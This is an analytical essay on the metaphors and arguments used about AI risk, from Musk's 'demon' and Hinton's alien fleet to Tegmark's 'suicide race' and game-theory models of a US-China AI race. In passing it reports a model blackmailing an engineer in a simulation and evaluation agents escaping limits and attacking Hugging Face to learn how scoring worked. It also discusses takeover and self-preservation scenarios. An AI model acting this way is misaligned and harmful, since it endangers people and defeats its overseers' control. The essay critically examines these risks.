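Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls that Hawking warned about real aliens in 2010. His reason was that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see what intelligent life might become. Yudkowsky would call that the magazine artist's mistake, since it predicts an alien's behaviour from our own. Yudkowsky is also afraid, but not for Hawking's reason, which was that aliens would be too much like us.

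### Musk's demon

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at a centenary symposium of MIT's aeronautics department. Most of the audience's questions were about space travel, according to Payne (2014), *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event*. Then someone asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI (transcribed in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*).

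CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes Musk's answer. He guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". He then said that "we're summoning the demon", and reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, which he said "doesn't work out".

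In the demon image, both the man and the demon can be blamed. The man with the pentagram is overconfident, much like the AI builders in Yudkowsky's chapter. The demon is wicked in its own right, unlike the enchanted broom in Wiener's favourite story, which only does as it is told. Musk stresses the man in his answer, and human foolishness is also his reason for wanting regulation, but listeners may well remember the demon better.

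Musk's image of summoning a demon also suggests a stricter policy than the oversight he asked for. If nobody can control the demon, checking the summoner's precautions does little good, and the obvious rule is to ban summoning altogether. Oversight fits the story only if regulators can forbid the summoning, and Musk did not say whether his would have that power. In December 2015 he responded differently, by helping to found OpenAI.

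Most of the coverage led with the demon, including *TIME*'s *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), which *Fortune* reprinted. Several reporters covered Musk's remarks on regulation but changed what he had said. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) turned his tentative "some regulatory oversight" into a strong suggestion that there must be strict regulations. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* said he wanted oversight "to prevent the machines from enslaving humanity", although he had wanted regulators to stop people from being foolish. It also turned the man with the pentagram into Satanists. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked the danger above that year's other frightening news. Both it and The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*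 reported Musk's remark that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

Some AI researchers thought such warnings were absurdly early. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about people developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their assumption that dangerous AI was far off looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then. Their objection to malevolence is a sound reply to warnings about a demon, but it doesn't address Bostrom and Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that was indifferent to people.

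### The second species

In his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo presented AI as a potentially powerful rival without comparing it to aliens or demons. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Ngo argues that humans control the world because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those things and do not want to obey us, he argues, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

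According to the report's conclusion, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. These AIs will pursue large, long-term goals, partly because many training environments reward pursuing goals. By default, their goals will conflict with ours, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The AIs could then take control of the future away from us.

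AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, lists objections. One is that a calculator beats every human at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. Another is that humans may owe their position more to culture, meaning the knowledge they store and share, than to individual intelligence. The calculator example shows that skill at one task doesn't necessarily bring power, but Ngo is talking about the skills people use to run the world. The point about culture may even make the risk worse, because an AI can pass on what it has learned by copying it, while people have to be taught.

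Ngo's first step has a human subject, "we", and the third concerns flaws in human tools. Anyone looking for responsible people can start with those who build the systems and choose how to train them. His remedy is mostly technical. Filan's (2022) interview with him, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, included discussion of how to align superhuman AI with human intentions and what limits the possible solutions.

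Yet "species" is an odd word for something people make, since real species evolve and have no maker to blame. Ngo puts it in quotation marks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds the argument persuasive but "very far from airtight logic", notes that people often bring in aliens at this point. In 2024 he shortened the argument to "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." This gives chimpanzees a choice they never had, since they did not invent humans and could not have prevented them.

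## AI described as an alien arrival, 2023 to 2026

In 2014, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors joked about a text message from aliens who would arrive in a few decades. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said "It is like aliens have landed on our planet" in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, an interview that began minutes after the news broke that he was leaving Google. He thought people had not quite noticed because the aliens "speak very good English".

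For 49 of his 50 years in the field, Geoffrey Hinton assumed that brains were better than anything researchers could build. He changed his mind when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. He now suspected that digital intelligence was better, largely because identical copies of a program can share what they learn. He compared such a system to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with your rare condition.

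### From a landing to a fleet

By 2025 Hinton was describing the aliens as in space rather than on Earth, in the telescope comparison that Keen On summarises. An anonymous blog post, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), has a fuller version, though the wording may not be Hinton's. In that version, the fleet is ten years away, its crew is far more intelligent than humanity, and the whole world unites in terror to prepare. Hinton then adds that people are building these aliens themselves.

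Hinton argues that people should be about as terrified of superintelligent AI as they would be if astronomers saw an alien fleet approaching, because AI may arrive about as soon and could take over just as completely. If they are calmer, he thinks it is because they misunderstand AI. In the abstract for his MIT talk, he blames the "crazy idea" that language models are "just stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without understanding them, and the belief that AIs cannot have genuine desires.

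The first step is plausible but untested. The second is weaker, because an invasion fleet has already set out and its crew has already decided to invade, and Hinton claims neither about AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that the main concern of AI systems at present is to achieve "whatever goal you give them". AI described this way sounds more like Wiener's enchanted broom, which does what it was told, than an invader.

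His odds also do not fit the image of an alien fleet, because people who had seen one through a telescope would be much surer than he was. In 2023 he was reluctant to give a number, and when pressed he credited Pascal with the rule that someone who knows very little about two possibilities should say 50%. He later gave 10 to 20%, but told Keen On that this meant only that "nobody's got a clue".

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science" in September 2026 and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton did predict in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and in the July 2025 session transcribed by Digital Watch, he said he had been wrong by about a factor of three. But his answer to Huang does not depend on the exact number. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that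 nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The bus is a better comparison than the fleet because it works even if the probability of disaster is modest, and because a passenger can refuse to board. Yet in the same interview Hinton went back to "alien beings" and said that we have only "a couple of years to adapt", which treats AI as something people cannot refuse. On the day the interview appeared, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists in calling for a more active response. They want an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and would record each failure of containment.

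### Mothers for invaders

Hinton's best-known proposal for surviving superintelligence makes sense only if AI is not an invader. It grew out of a 2023 interview in which he asked his interviewer for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only example he knew was a baby and its mother, which he found discouraging at the time. He said that mothers are built so that they cannot bear a baby's crying, and that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby is small compared with the future gap between humans and AI.

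By August 2025, Hinton was presenting the relationship between mother and baby, which he had earlier used as a discouraging example, as a remedy. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said of AI systems, as quoted by Fortune (2025). In Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, he contrasts this with the AI assistant that companies promise, because you can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". He told Zhao that technology leaders would probably resist the idea because they assume humans must stay in control.

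A superintelligence that could rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instincts. Hinton replies that most human mothers would not switch theirs off, even if life became easier. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a mother would judge the change by her current values, and by those values it would be bad for the baby. But the same reasoning applies to any goal, so an AI with a slightly wrong idea of caring for people would defend that idea just as firmly. It might also control people's lives, as mothers decide when babies eat and sleep.

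Hinton also expects some AIs to turn out badly, and wants the maternal ones to police them because humans could not. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, he admitted that the whole proposal "is not very good", according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

The proposal to give AI maternal instincts gives its builders a forward-looking responsibility that the comparison to an approaching alien fleet leaves out, because nobody on Earth could give such instincts to the fleet's crew. Hinton says as much in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, where he asks for "intelligent design of these beings" and complains that economic competition is designing them instead. He has also compared choosing training text to bringing up a child, whom nobody would teach to read from the diaries of serial killers. The AI is the child in that comparison and the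 mother in the proposal, but the two can be combined, since many parents hope that a well-raised child will look after them later.

Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub follows a similar line of thought. In the lecture at Queen's, he said that keeping a cute tiger cub does not end well unless you give it to a zoo or make sure it will never want to kill you. He chose a tiger rather than a lion because lions are social and might spare an owner they had bonded with. The cub's owner chose to keep it at home, unlike the people watching the alien fleet, who had no say in its arrival.

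### Harari's aliens and immigrants

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, compared AI to the arrival of an alien species at a London festival in September 2023. He said people would be terrified to hear that aliens would arrive in five years and take away our power over the world, even if they might be nice and cure cancer. He said we were in that situation, except that the threat was "coming from California". Taylor (2023) reports the speech in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*.

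Harari's version improves on the alien fleet comparison in two ways. It assumes only that the aliens end up in charge, not that they are hostile. It also places their builders in California, where the legislature and courts have authority over them, whereas no human law applies on another planet.

His remedies in that speech would suit a newcomer who already lives here. He wanted governments to deny bots freedom of speech, stop AI from passing as human, and tax large AI investments to pay for regulation. He thought "we can't just stop the development of technology", but said developers need not deploy everything they develop. That distinction has since become less reassuring, because testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

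At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AIs to immigrants instead of aliens. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports his warning that millions of AIs will enter every country at the speed of light, take jobs and change the culture. He said they might be loyal to foreign corporations or governments, and asked leaders whether they would recognise these immigrants as legal persons.

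He added a story about Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who lacked soldiers to fight the Picts and Scots. Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who won his battles and then took over the country for themselves. Historians doubt much of this, but it is a better parable than the alien species because someone invites the newcomers. Part of the fault lies with Vortigern, who wanted a quick solution to a real problem, as many governments do now.

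The immigrant comparison has an uglier side, because it applies familiar complaints about foreigners to software. Harari does attribute the hostility to others, asking how "some people" who object to a son or daughter's immigrant boyfriend would feel about an AI boyfriend, and the session report notes that human immigrants usually form local attachments. But the comparison gives listeners little reason for alarm unless they fear immigrants, and those who do hear a famous historian treat their complaints as common ground.

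Harari's immigrant metaphor also misdescribes how AI arrives. Immigrants decide to move and are responsible for their own conduct, whereas an AI system arrives in a country because a company sells access to it there. Calling AI systems "imports" would preserve Harari's point about foreign control and identify an importer, whom a government can tax, inspect or sue.

### Yudkowsky's civilisation and the shoggoth

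Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI to an alien civilization to argue for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his March 2023 essay for *TIME*, he told readers to "visualize an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", rather than a bookish thinker sending nasty emails. This civilization starts out confined to computers in a world of very slow and very stupid creatures. The essay reverses the roles in his 2008 story about the blinking stars, where humans were the fast minds inside the computer.

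*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, uses aliens mainly to make human values look strange. In one parable, birdlike aliens feel that a nest is correct only when it holds a prime number of stones, which is as obvious to them as the value of kindness is to people. The parable extends Bostrom's point about paperclips, since the birds could find our concerns as pointless as we find theirs.

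Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, discusses the "alien drives" that emerge from training in AI systems that are grown rather than crafted. "Alien" here means that the drives are not the ones the developers intended. The argument draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left their descendants with a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded for good answers may develop a drive toward something that merely accompanied good answers during training.

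The best-known picture of the idea appeared on Twitter at the end of December 2022. A user called Tetraspace drew two shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness*. One represented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on internet text. The other, which wore a small smiley-face mask, represented the same model after further training on people's ratings of its answers. Roose (2023) reported in *Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I.* that the artist meant the creature's real nature might be unknowable, not that it was evil.

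Shoggoths are an odd choice for a visitor from outside because, in Lovecraft's story, they are manufactured. An alien race makes them as labourers and controls them by hypnotic suggestion. The shoggoths develop minds of their own, learn to imitate their masters' voices and eventually rebel. The plot is close to that of *R.U.R.*, except that the makers are aliens. People who share the drawing of the monster tend to forget that it was made to work for others.

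In *Artificial intelligence is a familiar-looking monster*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accepted the picture of AI as a shoggoth but argued that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, since markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal and beyond any one person's understanding. If AI belongs in that family, the usual questions about who set up an institution and who profits from it also apply to AI.

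### Whether an alien threat would unite anyone

A common enemy might at least bring rivals together. On 21 September 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he sometimes thought how quickly the world's differences would vanish "if we were facing an alien threat from outside this world". He then asked whether an alien force was already among us, and named war and the threat of war, which are things governments do to each other. That December, without an alien threat to unite them, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles.

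Hinton makes a similar case for AI. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks countries cannot cooperate against cyberattacks or autonomous weapons because they use them against each other, but that no government wants AI to take over. He says the Chinese Communist Party and Donald Trump both want to stay in charge. In his view, if China found out how to stop AI from wanting power, it would tell the Americans at once, since a takeover that began in America would reach China too. He proposes a network of national institutes that would share research on making AI benevolent without revealing each country's most capable models.

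The argument for sharing that kind of research is good, but it is a weaker argument for slowing down, because a government can fear a takeover and still believe that its own AI will obey. No country owns a ship in an alien fleet, but every advanced AI has an owner, and a rival may see it as that owner's weapon. Harari's comparison of AIs to immigrants with foreign loyalties encourages this suspicion.

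The image of an approaching alien fleet can also encourage resignation, because nobody can stop the fleet from coming. Some of Hinton's remarks about AI sound resigned. In 2023 he saw no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would not pause. The Hoya describes him and Senator Bernie Sanders as urging regulation of AI "while reaffirming its inevitability" at Georgetown University in November 2025. A year later he told Kennedy that people could still do many things to prevent the worst, and that too little effort was going into how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence, a phrase that would also suit aliens who had already landed.

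Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to this tone in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They rejected the idea that the technological future is fixed and people must adapt to it, and called the race to build ever larger systems "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

Yudkowsky's essay shows that alien imagery does not have to produce resignation. But he has to add a premise that the image lacks, which is that nobody needs to build the alien civilisation. The title of the 2025 book opens with that premise, "if anyone builds it", which would not apply to an alien fleet that astronomers can already see.

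### How alien the systems are

The phrase "alien beings" implies that AI systems are beings and that they are unlike us. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, denies that they are beings. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his reply to Hinton, in which he says that researchers are making "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings.

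In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain how easily people could mistakenly sense a mind behind fluent, responsive text, much as they see faces in clouds. They call this "linguistic pareidolia". They do not conclude that every description of AI in mental terms is wrong, but they want separate evidence for each capacity that people attribute to a system.

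*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on another of Hinton's interviews, points out that a system can reason its way to self-preservation and resist control without anyone settling whether something is happening inside it. Similarly, a chess program can beat a person whether or not it is a being. So Lichtenberg is mistaken to infer that much of the urgency "deflates" if Marcus is right.

The second claim has different critics, including Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks the word "alien" is misleading. In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), she argued that such comparisons affect how much people trust AI systems and what laws they write for them. Language models learn from human text, as Karpathy pointed out, whereas a visitor from another planet would not have read any before arriving.

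Hinton supplies some of the best evidence for this objection. In his blackmail story, a language model running in a simulated company came up with a threat to reveal an engineer's affair, a very human form of blackmail. Hinton says it learned to do this "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet".

In his Queen's lecture, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton spent much of his time arguing that AI systems resemble us. Their false statements reminded him of John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, who testified honestly about Oval Office meetings without knowing that tapes existed. The tapes showed that some of those meetings had never happened. Hinton thinks human memory and language models both rebuild the past from what seems plausible. Big Technology's June 2026 interview with him, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, quotes him in its headline as calling AIs "Beings Like Us".

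To Hinton, the truly foreign part of AI is its hardware. Ten thousand copies of one model can each read a different part of the internet and then average what they have learned, and a model whose computers have all been destroyed can run again on new ones. These differences make AI more formidable, but its motives can't be inferred from them. Hinton draws his examples of motives from life on Earth. One is a baby in a high chair who repeatedly drops a spoon to get control of its mother. In Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, Hinton fears that AIs competing to copy themselves would acquire the nasty traits that people inherited from small bands of warring chimpanzees.

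Defenders of "alien" reasonably answer the point about training data by saying that human-sounding output does not show human aims. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting what people write is a different task from being a person who writes it. An actress can play a drunk convincingly while sober. Similarly, a model trained on human text would learn a great deal about anger and jealousy, but it might or might not have anything like them.

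The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Students would recognise that wish, but very few would join some 700 others in breaking into a company to satisfy it. The aim came from the way developers test and reward these systems, so studying an AI's training is a better way to predict its behaviour than thinking of it as an alien.

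### Whom the speakers name

Critics also say that talk of aliens obscures the companies' role. Gebru, Bender and colleagues wanted people to focus on the practices of the companies that claim to be building "powerful digital minds", rather than on the imaginary minds themselves. This criticism applies to many of the speakers' most quoted lines, but it is unfair to most of the speakers.

In the same interview in which he said the aliens had landed, Hinton blamed Microsoft for starting a market war by backing OpenAI, and praised Google for holding its own chatbots back until "there was no choice". He was hardly a neutral judge, since Google had bought his company for $44 million, and he said he was leaving Google partly to make his praise of it more credible. His excuse for Google, that a rival had forced it to act, closely resembles Anthropic's argument about China, which he later doubted.

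By June 2026 he was blaming the whole industry. He told an audience in New York that the "competitive race between companies" would produce beings that are not nice to us. He said that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would simply build a huge computer, while someone interested in the future of humanity would try many different approaches, hoping to develop better beings. Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay criticises OpenAI's plans and mocks the head of Microsoft for boasting that he had made Google dance, but its passage about the alien civilisation mentions neither company.

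The coverage usually names those responsible, but a few paragraphs away from the alien comparison, and much of the audience never gets that far. Heren's article for the British radio station LBC has "alien superintelligence" in its headline, and Hinton doesn't blame a company in any of the remarks it quotes. The only responsible party in The Next Web's October 2026 headline, "We're creating alien beings", is "we". Fortune's headline on Harari's 2023 speech did mention California, because Harari had said in a single sentence that the aliens were coming from there.

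## The "suicide race" argument, 2023 to 2026

Max Tegmark first wrote of a "suicide race" to defend a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety organisation he leads, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The loudest objection he heard was "But China!" In *TIME* the following month, he replied that six months would not decide a geopolitical race, and that losing control to Chinese minds was no scarier than losing it to digital minds that don't care about people.

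By October 2024 he had turned the phrase into an argument. His essay *The Hopium Wars* contrasts a suicide race with an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line", which here is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The next month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a race for AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) answered that such a race "is a suicide race" and a threat to American security. He called it "scientific fraud" for the commission's report to suggest that people could almost certainly control AGI. Fraud is too strong a word for a forecast that its writers may sincerely believe. Tegmark had also become more certain since 2023, when he thought the contest was "probably"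 a suicide race.

### The case for getting there first

Tegmark was attacking the claim that the United States must beat China to AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just made a careful version of that claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.

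The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", while offering a share in AI's benefits to every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme had offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

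This is a reasonable plan for someone who believes that the builders of powerful AI can control it and that a dictatorship that got it first might never lose power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the same fear more starkly in 2024, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). He called the alternative of an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post).

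Politicians and companies have used a cruder version against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. His examples include Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI, which warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that leads in AI don't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His reply is a good reason not to give up permanent rules for a brief lead, but it only partly answers Amodei, who thought a brief lead might be enough.

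Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. He also compares the argument to ones tobacco and oil companies have made against regulation, then says he won't pursue the question of motive. His better point is that supporters of the entente agree with him that AI smarter than humans could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control".

### Why winning might be worthless

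Tegmark's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the United States races to build AGI, China will race too, and both will neglect safety in order to win.
2. Whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it.
3. Loss of control harms everyone, including the side that came second.
4. So winning the race is worthless.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Tegmark stated it without qualification in a talk in Lisbon in November 2024, saying that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species" (reported in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*). *The Hopium Wars* is a little more cautious and calls it highly unlikely that anyone will find a method of control in time.

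He gives several reasons for this. Engineers are learning to build thinking machines before they understand how minds work, just as they built flying machines before they could build mechanical birds. Most safety work on language models has trained them not to *say* bad things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. AI companies also spend far less on controlling their systems than on making them more capable.

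Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he will argue that it is lying, because a company that expected to lose the race would want the winner to have the plan. But a company might keep a plan secret because it expects to win, or because the plan would reveal how its systems work. Some companies had also published outlines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated researcher that would work out how to align more powerful systems, or make them act as their developers intend. They add that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, which is better evidence for Tegmark's pessimism than the absence of a plan would have been.

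Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that one country should stop by itself. If China builds an AGI that nobody can control, Americans who held back will die along with everyone else. Tegmark quotes the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". But the computer plays both sides of every simulated war, so it can decide for both to stop, while a government can decide only for itself.

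Tegmark answers that each government will stop for selfish reasons. In Lisbon, he said of China's leaders, "They like their power," and asked why they would let a Chinese company build something that would take it away. He told a reporter at the same event that Americans should set safety standards "not to appease China, but simply for their own purposes" (Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). He expected that once both countries had standards, they would push the rest of the world into a treaty against building AGI until somebody had solved the control problem.

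This can be reconciled with his 2023 remark that no player can pause alone, because the players in that passage were companies, and a national law can stop all the companies in a country at once.

The standards would allow what Tegmark calls "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He would treat AGI like an unapproved drug. Its makers would have to quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines do, and the rules would cover development as well as sale for systems that might escape control. The definition of "tool AI" leaves the regulator to decide the hardest question, which is whether people can control a given system. But the proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, where it belongs if a mistake could kill everyone.

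### A game between two countries

A simple game shows how much depends on the second premise. Two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country gains 10 points for winning the race and loses 10 for being beaten. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, whoever caused it. If both race, they are equally likely to win. These numbers are invented and will stay fixed while the chance of catastrophe changes.

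Suppose first that any race has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. A country that races alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so its average payoff is 9.5 - 5 = 4.5. If both race, the chances of winning and being beaten cancel out, leaving each with a 5% chance of losing 100, an average payoff of -5. A country that holds back while the other races has a 95% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average payoff of -14.5. The table gives the same calculation for two other beliefs about risk.

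| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back against a racer | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in any race | 4.5 | -5 | -14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% in any race | -23 | -30 | -37 | Trust dilemma |
| 20% with one racer, 30% with two | -12 | -30 | -28 | Holding back is always better |

At 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing yields 4.5 instead of 0, and if the other races, racing yields -5 instead of -14.5. Both therefore race and get -5, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

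At 30%, a country no longer wants to race against one that is holding back, since 0 is better than -23. It still prefers to race if the other does, because -30 is better than -37. This is a trust dilemma, in which both countries want the same outcome and either would race only out of fear that the other will.

The last row assumes that competition itself adds to the danger, because two racers cut corners that a lone racer could take the time to avoid. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already racing does worse by joining (-30) than by holding back (-28). Each side should therefore hold back whatever the other does, which makes the line from *WarGames* good advice even for a single government.

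The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe passes one in eleven, or about 9%. The 10% that Tegmark takes from his survey of AI researchers is just above that threshold. Holding back is better in every case only if the second racer adds enough danger. If a lone racer creates a 20% chance of catastrophe, for example, the second must add more than 8 percentage points.

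"Suicide race" fits only some of these beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 5% is describing a dangerous contest with a real prize rather than suicide. At 30% the race is a terrible bet, but it is closer to Russian roulette than to suicide, since the players will probably survive. The phrase is accurate only if the first to finish is certain to lose control, as Tegmark said in Lisbon. Then every race ends at -100 for both sides, and a country loses nothing by holding back.

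Two people can therefore agree about China, democracy and the horror of extinction, and still disagree about racing because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%. If the second tells the first that the race is suicidal, they are assuming the higher estimate, which they still have to prove. Much of the argument between Tegmark and Amodei is a disagreement over estimates like these. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, has sliders that let readers enter their own.

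They also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Suppose defeat means a loss of 100, the same as catastrophe. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% risk of catastrophe and a trust dilemma at 30%. But at 30%, a country should now hold back only if it is about 63% sure that the other will too, up from 23% with the original numbers. The last row of the table changes more, because a country that fears defeat this much will join a race even if joining adds to the danger. Tegmark's argument is least persuasive to people who think life under a permanent dictatorship would be no better than extinction.

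### How the papers against racing change the numbers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Without estimating how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, they argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous and that governments face a trust dilemma.

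A technology that could defeat a nuclear power would give that power a reason to attack before anyone finished building it. Rivals could keep up with the American project if its secrets leaked, and would have more reason to bomb it if they didn't. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Sudden progress is the hardest kind to control. Even a successful project would give overwhelming power to the few people running it, who might use it against their own democracy.

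Katzke and Futerman add the costs of war and tyranny to the game's cost of losing control. This makes their case less dependent on Tegmark's second premise, but they still have to estimate the risk. They say both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if the probability of these disasters is "non-negligible". A 5% chance of catastrophe is hardly negligible, yet it still produces a prisoner's dilemma in the worked game. For both countries to prefer not to build, the combined risk has to be large enough to outweigh the prize.

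Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would race despite the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it races. The example depends on treating conquest and extinction as equally bad, which not everyone does. They quote Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind with an atomic test that might ignite the atmosphere.

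If the race is a trust dilemma, inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other side gets 0. It then makes sense for a country to cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many sites.

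Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think racers have in mind. Two countries that don't race get 3 each and two racers get 2 each, while a lone racer gets 4 and the country it beats gets 0. They lower the payoff for two racers from 2 to 1, because haste increases several independent risks and leaves less time for safety research, legislation and diplomacy. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals might be only slightly behind, or they might steal the winning system or sabotage the project.

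After these changes, the two philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is correct, because a country facing a restrained rival now gets 3 whether or not it races. But against a rival that races, racing still brings 1 instead of 0, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The case for restraint therefore also depends on showing that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. The philosophers argue that a country that races convinces others that they must race too, whereas one that holds back can still use agreements, sanctions or threats of sabotage. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

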